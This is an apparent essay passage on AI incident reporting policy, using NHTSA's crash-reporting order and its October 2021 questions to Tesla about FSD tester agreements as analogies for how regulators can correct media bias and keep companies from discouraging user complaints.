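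Publicity can also misdirect a regulator's attention. Famous products attract more news stories, so databases built from the news contain more incidents about them. Before comparing companies, a regulator should find out how many people use each product and whether complaints began before the first major story. It should also investigate a few products chosen at random, including some that nobody complains about. This would reveal defects that users miss and give the regulator a baseline for what it finds when there is no wave of complaints.

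Mandatory reports from companies partly solve both problems, because they don't depend on who has heard of the regulator. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending NHTSA's crash-reporting order for three more years, arguing that it gives the agency timely information about fast-changing technology. Opponents of the order in its present form reply that it will soon cover most new cars, because driver assistance is becoming so common, and that NHTSA should set up such a large scheme through formal rulemaking. AI regulators will face the same problem if they lower their reporting thresholds. They could avoid some of it by asking for full reports only of serious incidents and monthly totals of the rest.

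Companies may also discourage complaints if a high count leads to an investigation. In October 2021 NHTSA questioned Tesla about agreements that restricted what early testers of FSD could share, because the agency relies on consumers' reports to find defects. An AI company could similarly discourage reports by hiding its feedback button, making its form longer or threatening to close the accounts of people who probe its models.

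Regulators should check whether users can report a problem from inside the product, whether the company keeps the session record when they do, and how quickly it investigates serious reports. They shouldn't rank companies by the number of complaints they receive, because a company with an easy feedback button would look worse than one that makes users search for an email address. They should also forbid companies from punishing users for contacting a regulator, and let users copy the regulator on any report they make to the company.
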